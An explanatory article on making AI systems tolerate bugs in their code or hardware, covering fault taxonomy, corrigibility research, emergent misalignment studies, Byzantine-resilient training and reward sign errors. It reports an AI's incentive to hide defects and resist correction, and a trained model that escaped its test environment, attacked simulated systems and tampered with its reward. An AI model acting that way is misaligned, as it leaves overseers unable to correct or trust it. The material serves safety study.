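# Keeping an AI system beneficial when its own code or execution is faulty

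## What does it mean for an algorithm to stay beneficial despite bugs?

An algorithm stays beneficial despite bugs if it still does people enough good, or little enough harm, when programmers have made some mistakes in building or running it. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people want, and much of it concerns which objective would lead a capable system to outcomes people welcome. But programmers also have to turn that objective into code, run the code to train a model, and run the model on real machines, and they can make mistakes at each step.

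Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, defines alignment as fitting the goals of algorithms to human preferences. He calls alignment robust when it withstands a list of problems, the first of which is algorithmic bugs. The others are flawed models of the world, reward hacking (collecting a high score in ways the designers did not want), biased data, unforeseen side effects, distributional shift (conditions in use that differ from those in training), adversarial attacks and moral uncertainty. He adds that the weakest component often limits a system's robustness, so anyone who wants robust alignment has to look at the system from end to end.

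### From an intention to a running machine

Mistakes can enter at several points when people build and run a mail filter that learns to recognise junk. Its builders start with an intention, which is to hide junk and deliver everything else. They write a specification, which states what the system should do, including the objective it should pursue. Then they write an implementation, the code and configuration meant to meet the specification. In machine learning, the implementation has two parts. Training code adjusts the numbers that make up a model until the model sorts example messages well. Running code passes new messages to the finished model and acts on its output. Execution happens when physical machines run either part.

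| Link in the chain | In the mail filter | A mistake there |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | "Let as little junk as possible reach the inbox" | It leaves out the cost of losing a genuine message |
| Training code | A script that reads old, correctly labelled messages and adjusts the model | The script skips every message with an attachment, so the model never learns from one |
| Trained model | A file of numbers | An engineer uploads last month's half-trained file under the new file's name |
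| Running code | The mail program, which discards messages above a set junk score | Someone types 0.09 for 0.9, and mildly suspicious messages vanish |
| Hardware | The server's processor and memory | A memory cell flips, and one message gets a wrong score without any crash |

The table has no row for the intention because the other rows are judged against it. In the training-code row, the script mishandles old messages and labels that are themselves correct, which is a different problem from bad training data.

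How hard a mistake is to undo depends on where it is. Correcting the threshold fixes the filter from the next message on. Correcting the training script changes nothing until the team retrains the model, because the existing model file still lacks what the old script left out. Careful design and coding also don't protect a system from hardware faults. In a survey of formal methods for fault-tolerant systems, Gaertner remarks that even systems with a proof of correctness can fail because of physical faults.

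### Fault and failure

Engineers who build computers for aircraft, power stations and medical devices have long needed exact terms for how systems go wrong. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a vocabulary that grew from more than two decades of committee work. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and correct service is service that implements that function. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

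The mistyped threshold shows how fault, error and failure connect. The 0.09 in the configuration file is a dormant fault as long as every message scores either below 0.09 or above 0.9. When a genuine message scores 0.3, the program marks it as junk, which is an error in its internal state. If nothing overwrites the mark, the message disappears, which is a failure even if the recipient never finds out. Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues also observe that most of the faults left in large and complex software are elusive, meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which testers find very hard to reproduce.

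When one component fails, its wrong output acts as a fault in any component that depends on it. The training script that skips attachments fails by producing a defective model, which then gives wrong scores to a mail program that may itself contain no mistake. Avižienis and colleagues note that builders also inherit faults from ready-made components, which usually contain some, and from faulty development tools.

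They define failure as a departure from a system's intended function rather than from its written specification. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, and they count the defect in the specification as a fault too. Questions about bugs need a narrower definition, because otherwise every bad objective would count as a bug. Here, a fault is a defect in the implementation or an error in the execution, and a bug is a fault in code or configuration. The mail filter's one-sided objective is a design flaw, since it would do harm even if every programmer implemented it perfectly.

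### The requirement, stated exactly

Let P be the design, and suppose that P is good, so that a system which matched it exactly would benefit people. Let F be a fault class, the set of faults that a claim of tolerance covers. For each fault f in F, let P_f be the system with that fault in it. (This follows common practice: Gaertner describes formalisms that model faults as transformations of a program or of its specification.) Let V be the value of a system to people over its whole period of use, and v_min the lowest value they will accept. The requirement is

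V(P_f) ≥ v_min for every f in F.

It helps to set V to zero for a world without the system. As an invented example, suppose the mail filter as designed is worth 100 a year to its user. With the attachment bug it is worth 60, with the flipped memory cell 99, and with the wrong threshold −500, because a job offer went missing. If v_min is zero and F contains these three faults, the filter fails the requirement because of the wrong threshold, even though it is still useful with either of the other two faults.

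A weaker version allows exceptions:

Pr[V(P_f) ≥ v_min] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the faults in F, each weighted by how likely it is. If the wrong threshold has a weight of 2 percent, the filter passes with δ = 0.02. It would also pass if the loss were 5,000,000 instead of 500, since δ limits how often the value falls below the minimum and puts no limit on how far. Avižienis and colleagues avoid this gap by defining dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent *and* more severe than is acceptable. A probabilistic claim about an AI system needs both halves.

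δ is also easy to confuse with an ordinary error rate. Hoang points out that an algorithm that is right 99.9999 percent of the time is still wrong once in a million decisions, so a recommender system making billions of decisions a day would be wrong thousands of times a day. Those mistakes are scattered, whereas a bug in shared code can affect every decision that uses the code, for every user, until someone repairs it. A 2 percent chance of the wrong threshold therefore means a 2 percent chance that the whole service goes wrong at once.

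The weights are also hard to estimate for bugs. Manufacturers can estimate how often a memory chip fails, but for accidental mistakes in software, Avižienis and colleagues reported that the field considered a probabilistic evaluation of safety unfeasible, or its results not significant, because there was no accepted basis for it in probability theory. They mention that, as one consequence, some specifications list the types and numbers of faults a system must tolerate. This is the "every f in F" version, which is usually the more honest choice for bugs because someone has to write F down.

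### Why no design tolerates every bug

If F contains all possible bugs, and so every possible alteration of the code, no design can qualify. Any design P, written out as a program, is a finite string of symbols. So is any harmful program Q that the same machine can run, with V(Q) < v_min. Some finite series of deletions and insertions therefore turns P into Q. F contains this alteration, f, so P_f = Q and V(P_f) < v_min. Safeguards inside P don't help, because the same edits delete them. The argument applies to every P, so better engineering of P cannot avoid this result.

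One way to try to escape the difficulty is to choose a machine on which no program can do harm, such as one without a network connection or anything to control. The requirement then holds for every P, but only because the hardware is isolated, and an unrestricted F would include faults in that isolation. Isolation is also harder to be sure of than it looks. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which an evolutionary search, set to produce an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

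Another reply is that programmers do not accidentally type out a harmful program. That is true, and it amounts to restricting F by giving nearly all alterations negligible weight. Restricting F to small alterations gives no guarantee without a further argument about their effects, because a small change in a program's text can greatly change what it does.

Fault tolerance in practice depends on the restriction. LibreTexts' *Tolerating Active Faults* gives the general rule that designers can cope only with "specific, anticipated faults", and only if the system detects them. To specify the faults, designers can use the classification by Avižienis and colleagues, which has eight viewpoints. These include whether a fault arises in development or in use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or software, by accident or by malice, and whether it is permanent. The eight viewpoints would give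 256 combinations, of which they judge 31 likely. A usable F for the mail filter might be "any single wrong value in the configuration file, any single flipped memory cell, and the loss of any one server".

If F is too narrow, the faults that occur in operation will differ from the ones the designers assumed, and the guarantee, though true, will not apply. If designers widen F to include components that misbehave in arbitrary ways, engineers need more spare parts and more complicated mechanisms, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that the added complexity can make the whole system less dependable.

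### Three strengths of the requirement

What counts as good behaviour under a fault depends on where v_min lies, and on whether people can step in.

The most demanding version requires that the fault change nothing that matters, meaning that V(P_f) stays close to V(P). Engineers call this masking. Computer networks do it constantly, with protocols that resend lost data and routing algorithms that find a way around broken links, so that a person reading a web page notices neither problem (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009). However, a system that absorbs faults silently may also hide the gradual loss of the spare capacity that absorbs them, until one more fault is fatal. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with some way of detecting errors.

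When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system enters a state that is harmless but not useful, such as stopping, so V(P_f) is about zero. In fault-tolerance theory, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property means that some good thing eventually does. A masking system preserves both kinds of property under a fault, while a fail-safe system preserves only safety.

In the weakest version the system misbehaves but people can still correct it. Here V(P_f) depends on time. Suppose the faulty system does harm h per day, that operators repair it after t days, and that it then yields a benefit b per day for the rest of a period of T days. Its total value is

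V = −h·t + b·(T − t),

which is at least zero as long as t ≤ b·T/(b + h). If the harm per day is nine times the benefit and the period is a year, the operators have about 36 days. The formula assumes that the harm accumulates steadily and ends with the repair. One irreversible act on the first day would break the assumption, and then a willingness to accept correction is worth nothing.

Correctability also depends on more than the software. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance from maintenance, which needs outside help, but they observe that repair can itself be seen as fault tolerance in a larger system that includes the people doing the repairs. For an AI system, this means both that P_f has to remain open to change and that somebody has to notice the failure in time. An agent that accepts every correction still does not meet this requirement if its operators see no reason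 to make one.

### When stopping is safe

Whether a faulty system can safely shut down depends on what it is used for, though many discussions of AI safety treat shutdown as harmless. If a chatbot detects an internal fault and stops answering, the user is usually only inconvenienced and can look elsewhere. But a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if a ventilator stops.

In dependability terminology, a system is fail-halt if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. It is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm they do is about as large as the benefit of correct service. A chatbot that halts on every fault is both, but a ventilator that does the same is only fail-halt, because its failures are catastrophic.

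The problem is that a V of zero stood for a world without the system, and a patient on a ventilator is no longer in that world. The doctors chose the machine over other ways of keeping the patient alive, and those alternatives may be unavailable when it stops. The same can happen with software that began as a convenience. If a hospital lets an AI system sort its emergency calls and sends the human dispatchers home, a halt that would have been harmless in the first week may cause harm by the second year.

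Aerospace engineers specify different behaviour for successive faults. A "fail-operational, fail-safe" specification requires equipment to keep working after one fault and at least reach a safe condition after a second. Where people depend on an AI system from minute to minute, a similar requirement is more suitable than an off switch alone.

### How the idea entered alignment research

Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI systems more intelligent than people. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify beneficial goals, and how to make sure the agent cooperates with its programmers as they improve it, "given that mistakes in early AI systems are inevitable". Their section on the third question is titled "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs".

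Soares and Fallenstein start from how programmers fix software now, which is to shut the system down and change its source code. A much more capable system might acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create further agents, which could leave its original programmers with only doubtful control. By default, it would also have an incentive to keep its preferences, including mistaken ones, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody replaces it with another. Soares and Fallenstein therefore look for agents that reason as if they were incomplete and possibly flawed in dangerous ways, and so accept correction, which they call corrigible reasoning. One of their small test problems is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

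This is the weakest of the three strengths, in which operators do the repair, and the agenda relies largely on it for error tolerance. The agenda also mentions containment, and agents with an incentive to have little effect on the world, which would limit the harm done before any repair. It leaves finding bugs in advance to others. Soares and Fallenstein call program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs, but omit it mainly because an active community already studies it. That division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the disposition to accept correction exposed to bugs, since programmers must implement that disposition too. Avižienis and colleagues made the same point earlier about fault tolerance in general, which they call a recursive concept because the protective mechanisms themselves need protection against faults.

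Two years later, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, also at MIRI, divided the work into value specification and error tolerance. Value specification makes it easier to state intended goals as objective functions. Error tolerance is the design of systems that avoid large side effects and harmful incentives even when the objective function does not perfectly match human intentions. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about human and programmer error in general, but this definition concerns the narrower case of an imperfect objective, which belongs in the top row of the table above.

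The narrower definition still has some bearing on bugs. A limit on side effects would restrain a system with a wrong objective whether someone had misjudged human values or mistyped a number, but it would not protect against a bug in the code that measures side effects. Taylor and colleagues also describe a danger that applies to both kinds of mistake. A learning system that can represent its programmers' beliefs, and that knows its objective is defective, has an incentive to hide the defect, because its current objective is unlikely to be achieved once they repair it. If it succeeded, operators would not notice the defect and so could not correct it. Taylor and colleagues concede that the line between their two goals can be blurry, because people also value protection from programmers' mistakes, and a full statement of human values would have to include that.

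Hoang's 2020 list is broader than either agenda and includes "algorithmic bugs", but he says little about them, and they are the only item for which he gives no reference. His roadmap divides an aligned system into parts that collect data, infer the state of the world, judge how desirable that state is, compute rewards, and choose actions. He expects early versions of the parts that produce the reward to have flaws, and wants the system to have incentives to keep improving them. The closest he comes to a remedy for faulty execution is running many copies of each part. A learner that relies on one computer for its rewards gets none if that computer crashes, but a few crashes barely change a reward aggregated from many computers. This helps when machines fail separately, but copies of the same program share its bugs, and if they all compute the same wrong reward, the aggregate is also wrong.

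## How does this differ from robustness to bad training data?

A learning algorithm is robust to bad training data if it still produces an acceptable model when some of its examples are wrong. Researchers who study this problem usually assume that the algorithm runs as its programmers wrote it. Those who study robustness to bugs don't assume this, so they must also consider how a model could turn out harmful even when every example is right.

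Bad data changes what the training code is given, while a bug changes the code itself. Many defences against bad data are part of that code, so a bug can defeat them. A filter that throws out suspicious examples can cope with many kinds of bad data if the filter and all the code after it work. But a bug can disable the filter, or spoil good examples once they have passed it.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They study training in which many users each compute a contribution from their own data. They define data poisoning as a user fabricating a dataset and then carrying out every other step as expected.

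### Emergent misalignment: bad data, correct code

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and described it in *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models, which means they trained finished models a little further on new examples. Their main dataset had 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security hole. No user asked for insecure code, and no answer warned of it. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues also removed all comments from the code and searched it for words that might reveal it was insecure. After this training, models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations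 unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

Betley and colleagues used two other datasets as controls. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the purpose makes the difference, because a helpful assistant might well write insecure code for a teacher, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user looks malicious.

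The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. Betley and colleagues tested models with eight open-ended questions and 48 more that were preregistered. A referee objected that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the preregistered questions about 3 percent of the time or less. Betley and colleagues replied that the rates were much higher for the newer GPT-4.1, and cited a follow-up in which Chua and colleagues had measured 48 percent in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code.

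Bad examples from other fields have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Each set of incorrect advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

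The training examples do not even have to be harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent after training on mildly wrong mathematics to over 60 percent after training on the most wrong mathematics. They think the cause is a conflict inside the model, which learns to assert what it still represents as false. They also taught the model single false facts and measured how strongly it still represented the true ones. Excluding one exception, about Pluto, this measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96. That result comes from 11 facts and one model, and a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

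Other researchers doubt that the effect is as general as it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote datasets in another format without changing their content, for example by turning medical advice into code, and misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that most of the apparent recovery of misaligned models after very few good examples depended on response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. These disputes concern the size and cause of the effect, and none concerns a bug. The controlled comparisons kept the training procedure the same and changed only the examples.

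### Flipped labels and a flipped sign

A mistake in the data and a mistake in the code can produce exactly the same model. Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers, and the developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Let y be +1 if people prefer the first answer and −1 if they prefer the second, and let d be the first answer's score minus the second's. A standard training program reduces the loss

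ℓ = log(1 + e^(−y·d)),

which is small when the preferred answer has the much higher score.

Suppose people prefer the first answer and the scores are 2 and 1, so d = 1. The loss is 0.31, and a training step raises d further. If someone has swapped every label in the file, y becomes −1, the loss is 1.31, and the step lowers d. Suppose instead the labels are right but a programmer has typed the subtraction in the wrong order, so the training code uses −d. Only the product y·d enters the loss, and (−y)·d equals y·(−d), so the two mistakes lead to the same step on every comparison. Two runs, one with each mistake, that start with the same weights and read the comparisons in the same order will produce the same reward model, which gives high scores to answers people dislike. A language model trained to earn those scores learns to give such answers. The sign can also flip later, in the code that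 passes rewards to the language model, as happened once when OpenAI researchers were training a version of GPT-2.

An auditor who rereads a hundred stored comparisons will find swapped labels almost at once, but not a subtraction error in the loss function. A programmer can find that error by running the loss function on one invented comparison, though this check will miss swapped labels. Testing the finished reward model can reveal either mistake, as long as the test comparisons come from another source. A model trained on swapped labels may agree very well with comparisons set aside from the same file.

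Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a second language model as a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. The trained models became misaligned in many of these domains, and more so when they started from a version without safety training. o3-mini wrote its own answers during training, so there was no file of bad answers to inspect beforehand. Wang and colleagues built this grader on purpose, but a programmer who accidentally reversed the output of a grader that rewarded accurate answers would create much the same training signal.

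### When code spoils good data

Much of the code for training a model only prepares data. When that code has a bug, the learning code still works but receives the wrong examples. Running the buggy program A′ on data D then gives the same result as running the correct program A on some other data D′, or A′(D) = A(D′). Whether a data check finds the mistake depends on where in the process someone runs it. The table compares four ways the same preferences can end up reversed.

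| Mistake | Labels in the stored file | Labels that reach the learning code | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misread the instructions and mark the worse answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A labelling script swaps the columns before saving | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A loading script swaps the columns after opening the file | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The loss code subtracts in the wrong order | Right | Right | Wrong |

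The faulty loading script is the easiest to overlook. A team might audit its stored file and test its loss function, find both correct, and still train a reversed model. The team would catch the mistake by printing a few comparisons as the learning code receives them.

A loading script can also mismatch questions and answers, say by shifting the answers down one row. Each question and answer would still be harmless on its own, but nearly every pair would be false. The results of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, since the model would be learning answers that conflict with what it knows. But even their most nonsensical answers were written in reply to the question asked, so a model trained on mismatched answers might become incoherent instead of misaligned.

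### Byzantine-resilient learning

Researchers in Byzantine-resilient learning deliberately ignore the difference between bad data and bad computation. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" component is one that may behave in any way, including the worst possible way. Developers train large models on many machines. In a simple arrangement, a central server sends the model's current parameters to n workers. Each worker uses its share of the data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest. The server combines the estimates and moves the parameters the opposite way.

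In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) aim to tolerate failures including crashes, computation errors, stalled processes and biased shares of data. The server receives only a gradient from each worker and treats a missing one as zero, so it doesn't need to distinguish between a worker that crashed, one that miscalculated and one that learned from poisoned data.

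Servers typically average the gradients that workers send. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single faulty worker can make this average equal any vector U by sending n·U minus the sum of the other gradients, where n is the number of workers. Their proof covers weighted averages too. A server could instead choose the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two faulty workers can defeat that rule. One sends an extreme gradient, which moves the average far away, and the other sends a gradient at the new average, which the server then chooses.

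Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant gradients. If the server has to tolerate f faulty workers, it gives each gradient a score by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses the gradient with the lowest score. The guarantee requires

2f + 2 < n,

so ten workers can include at most three faulty ones. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raises the limit to any number below half, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no rule can be robust, in their sense, once half the workers are faulty.

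Krum's guarantee also requires the correct workers' gradients to be similar enough. By the formula from Blanchard and colleagues, if one of ten workers is faulty, the typical error of a correct worker's gradient must be less than about a fifth of the true gradient's length. If three are faulty, it must be less than about a ninth.

Suppose that ten workers train a model with a single parameter and that the correct gradient is 1. Nine workers send 1. The tenth miscalculates and sends −100. The mean is (9 − 100)/10 = −9.1, so a server that averages moves the parameter in the wrong direction by about nine times the correct distance. The median is 1. Krum, set to tolerate one faulty worker, scores each value by the sum of its squared distances from its seven nearest neighbours and picks the value with the lowest score. Every correct value scores 0 and the faulty one scores 7 × 101² = 71,407, so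 the server uses 1. It would also use 1 if the tenth worker had sent −100 after calculating correctly from poisoned data.

The median of the workers' gradients can fail even when most workers are sound, because correct gradients vary in practice. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three correct gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1, and two faulty ones, −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign.

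Now suppose that engineers repair the tenth machine and then install an update containing a sign error on all ten. Every worker sends −1, so the mean and median are both −1 and every Krum score is 0. These rules work by finding gradients that differ from the rest, and here there are none. Bareilles and colleagues remark that when n − f of the inputs are identical, any reasonable rule should return their shared value, which here is wrong.

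The theorem about Krum no longer applies, because it allows at most three faulty workers and here all ten are faulty. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the server is reliable. If the server's code adds the gradient when it should subtract it, the model gets worse even if all ten workers compute their gradients correctly and the server combines them correctly.

Critics have called the Byzantine assumption unrealistic where trustworthy machines do the work, because such machines rarely send the most damaging gradient possible. Farhadkhani and colleagues respond with a theorem about training in which users share a common model but also keep personal ones. They assume, among other things, that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and that users who supply enough honest data recover the model they want. Under these assumptions, if a user can steer the common model to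 a target by sending false gradients that settle to a fixed value, they can also steer it as close as they like to that target with false data alone, and the reverse is also true. So if a buggy machine's wrong gradients settle this way, some poisoned dataset could have produced nearly the same common model. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, because their losses aren't convex.

Bad training data and faulty code leave different evidence, even when they do equal damage. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that someone who poisons a dataset can hand over all of it and prove that every calculation on it was correct. With a bug, the dataset is sound, and repeating the calculation with independently written code will give a different result.

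### Which data defences also work against bugs

Cleaning the data helps against wrong labels but can make a sign error worse. Suppose a fraction p of the comparisons have the wrong label, and the reward model starts with equal scores for both answers. With the loss above, the average push on d towards the preferred answer is (1 − 2p)/2. The push is 0.4 if 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and 0.5 if the team corrects them all. With the sign error these become −0.4 and −0.5, so better labels train the wrong preference faster. Adding good comparisons to dilute the bad ones fails for the same reason.

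Dilution is not fully reliable against bad data either. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. But when the model was told to answer in a format resembling the coding tasks, the rate was 22.3 percent for a mixture with 20 percent insecure code and 25.0 percent for one with 90 percent.

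Inspection finds only mistakes that have already happened by the time someone looks, and it misses some of those. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran a standard safety filter over their sets of false facts, and it flagged at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any set. Two filters they tried flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Either filter would probably pass a file of harmless answers that a labelling script had scrambled. Comparing the answers with an independent source would work better in that case, but it would still miss a mistake in the loss code.

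Some researchers try to trace a model's harmful answers to the training examples that caused them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, tests whether insecure code and the resulting harmful answers push a model's parameters in similar directions. If the training code has a reversed sign, this tracing may point to correct examples, and an investigator who assumes the training code works could delete good data.

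Krum and similar rules also apply to bugs that affect a minority of workers, such as a bad software installation on one machine, but not to bugs in code that all the workers share.

Retraining on good examples can help whatever the original cause, but programmers have to repair any faulty training code first. If the sign error is still there, every extra example pushes the model further the wrong way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, 0.41 percent of answers to prompts that resembled the coding tasks were still misaligned after 10,000 good examples.

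Testing the finished model carries over best, because testers can recognise a harmful answer without knowing whether data or code caused it. But they have to ask the right questions. Dubiński and colleagues knew their bad examples were about code, so they knew which format to try. A bug that spoils only certain examples, such as those above some length, could also leave a model that misbehaves only in similar cases. Testers who don't know about the bug would have no particular reason to try those cases.

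## Which failures does the requirement cover, and which does it leave out?

The requirement covers failures that happen because the system's code or its execution departed from the design. These failures would not have happened if every programmer had written exactly what the design called for and every machine had run that code exactly. If the harm would have happened anyway, the requirement leaves it out, because the cause lies in the design, in what training made of it, in the conditions the system met, or in what someone used it for.

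### Verification and validity

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Its example of a validity problem is a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container and is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot will dump its dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Its code may be perfect, but its designers gave it the wrong task and should have asked for a clean floor.

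Suppose the designers did ask for a clean floor, but a programmer connected the reward to a sensor in the dirt container instead of the camera that inspects the floor. This robot will also dump and collect the same dirt all day. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching, so someone has to compare the code with the design to find out whether a bug is to blame.

Russell and colleagues write a verification theorem about a design in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". They describe two ways in which a verified system can still do harm: φ may be false in the real world, or ψ may be a poor statement of what people want. A third possibility is that the theorem is true of the design but the running system doesn't match the design. A full argument that a system is beneficial therefore needs three premises:

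- M: the running system matches the design.
- φ: the environment is as the designers assumed.
- G: a system that satisfies ψ does people good.

Tolerating bugs means getting an acceptable outcome when M is false but φ and G are true. Engineers can try to prove M because the design and the code are both definite objects. They can't prove G this way because, as Russell and colleagues point out, "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to prove it against.

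The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, still uses this division. It has separate chapters on defining a system's purpose, building the system, and assessing whether it works as specified.

### Sorting the failures

The robot vacuum cleaner can go wrong in all the ways that matter here.

| Type of failure | Example | Covered? |
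|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward code | The reward depends on the container sensor instead of the floor camera | Yes |
| Wrong training code | A script discards every recording made near stairs | Yes |
| Wrong configuration | Someone enters the top speed in the wrong units | Yes |
| Wrong serving code | The robot's software feeds the model a mirror image of the room | Yes |
| Hardware error | A damaged memory cell changes a number in the stored map | Yes |
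| Bad objective | The designers reward dirt collected | No |
| Learned harmful goal | All the dirt in training was dark, so the robot learns to remove dark objects, including jewellery | No |
| Unfamiliar input | The robot meets wet paint for the first time and spreads it through the house | No |
| Misuse | The owner uses the robot's camera to spy on a lodger | No |

The excluded failures may well do more harm than the covered ones. They are excluded because the requirement assumes the design P is good, and making the code match P more closely wouldn't prevent them.

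Whether the requirement covers a failure depends on where the failure starts. A mirror image of a room is an unfamiliar input, and the model may react to it as badly as it would to wet paint. But a mistake in the serving code produced the mirror image, so the requirement covers whatever the robot then does.

The test also requires a design detailed enough to depart from. If the designers never set a top speed, a robot that moves fast enough to knock people over has no bug in this sense. A developer could keep nearly every fault from counting as a bug by leaving the design vague. So a claim to tolerate bugs is meaningful only if the developer wrote the design down beforehand.

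### Is a learned harmful goal a bug?

Correct training code can produce a model with a goal nobody wanted, and many people would call such a model buggy. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward or matches the examples, and several different goals may produce that behavior equally well. In emergent misalignment, for example, the code works, but the model learns something far broader than the bad examples it was trained on.

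There is a reasonable case for counting a trained model's wrong parameters as bugs. Parameters determine the model's behavior, as handwritten rules do in ordinary software, so it seems arbitrary to call a wrong rule a bug and a wrong parameter something else. Developers also specify how a model should behave. If they specify that it should be honest, a model that lies departs from the specification. Avižienis and colleagues define failure as any departure from the intended function, so they would count the lie as a failure.

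The case against is that nobody could find this "bug" by comparing the code with the design. Another team could write the training program again from the same design, run it on different machines, and get a model with much the same tendency. Neither code review nor a proof that the program implements the intended learning algorithm would reveal the problem. Russell and colleagues treat that proof as a separate problem from whether the agent will learn to meet its design criteria. For learning, they report that theory gives only probable and approximate guarantees, mostly in unrealistic settings, and that even these need prohibitively large samples.

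The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the design. A learned goal is a result of P if P is only the procedure for training and running a model, but a departure from P if P also includes the behaviour that developers hoped for. The narrower reading is more useful here, because under the wider one the requirement would cover most of alignment, and nobody could then write down the fault class F.

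The requirement doesn't cover a case that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A model in training picked up a habit of writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had one, then began doing so on tasks that didn't. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. Its account doesn't attribute the habit to a coding error.

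But a bug can also cause a bad goal. A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task plus the code that scores attempts at it. Anthropic has found that defective environments, especially those that allow cheating or can be solved only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its environments for about a month, and in that time flagged over 10 percent of those in use for problems "ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration".

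That figure includes both covered and excluded cases. If scoring code accepts wrong answers because of a typing mistake, the requirement covers the mistake and the habit of cheating that follows from it. If the code works as its designers intended but they overlooked a loophole, the objective was bad, and the requirement doesn't cover the failure. Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to conform to an agreed specification, which should make it easier to tell the two cases apart.

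To study the effects of defective training environments, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models misbehaved as much. A fault in scoring code can thus give a model a tendency to misbehave that remains after the code is fixed.

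### Faults that someone causes on purpose

Russell and colleagues list security, meaning protection against intentional manipulation by unauthorised people, separately from verification and validity. A guarantee about accidental faults may give no security, because attackers choose faults deliberately.

Deliberately chosen memory errors can undo a model's safety training, even if random ones almost never would. Suppose a model occupies 10¹² bits of memory, and flipping any one of 1,000 particular bits would make it dangerous. A random flip has a one in a billion chance of hitting one of them, but an attacker who knows which bits matter and can change them succeeds every time. Hoang similarly points out that hackers may submit only the inputs that an algorithm gets wrong, and a very low average error rate does not protect against them.

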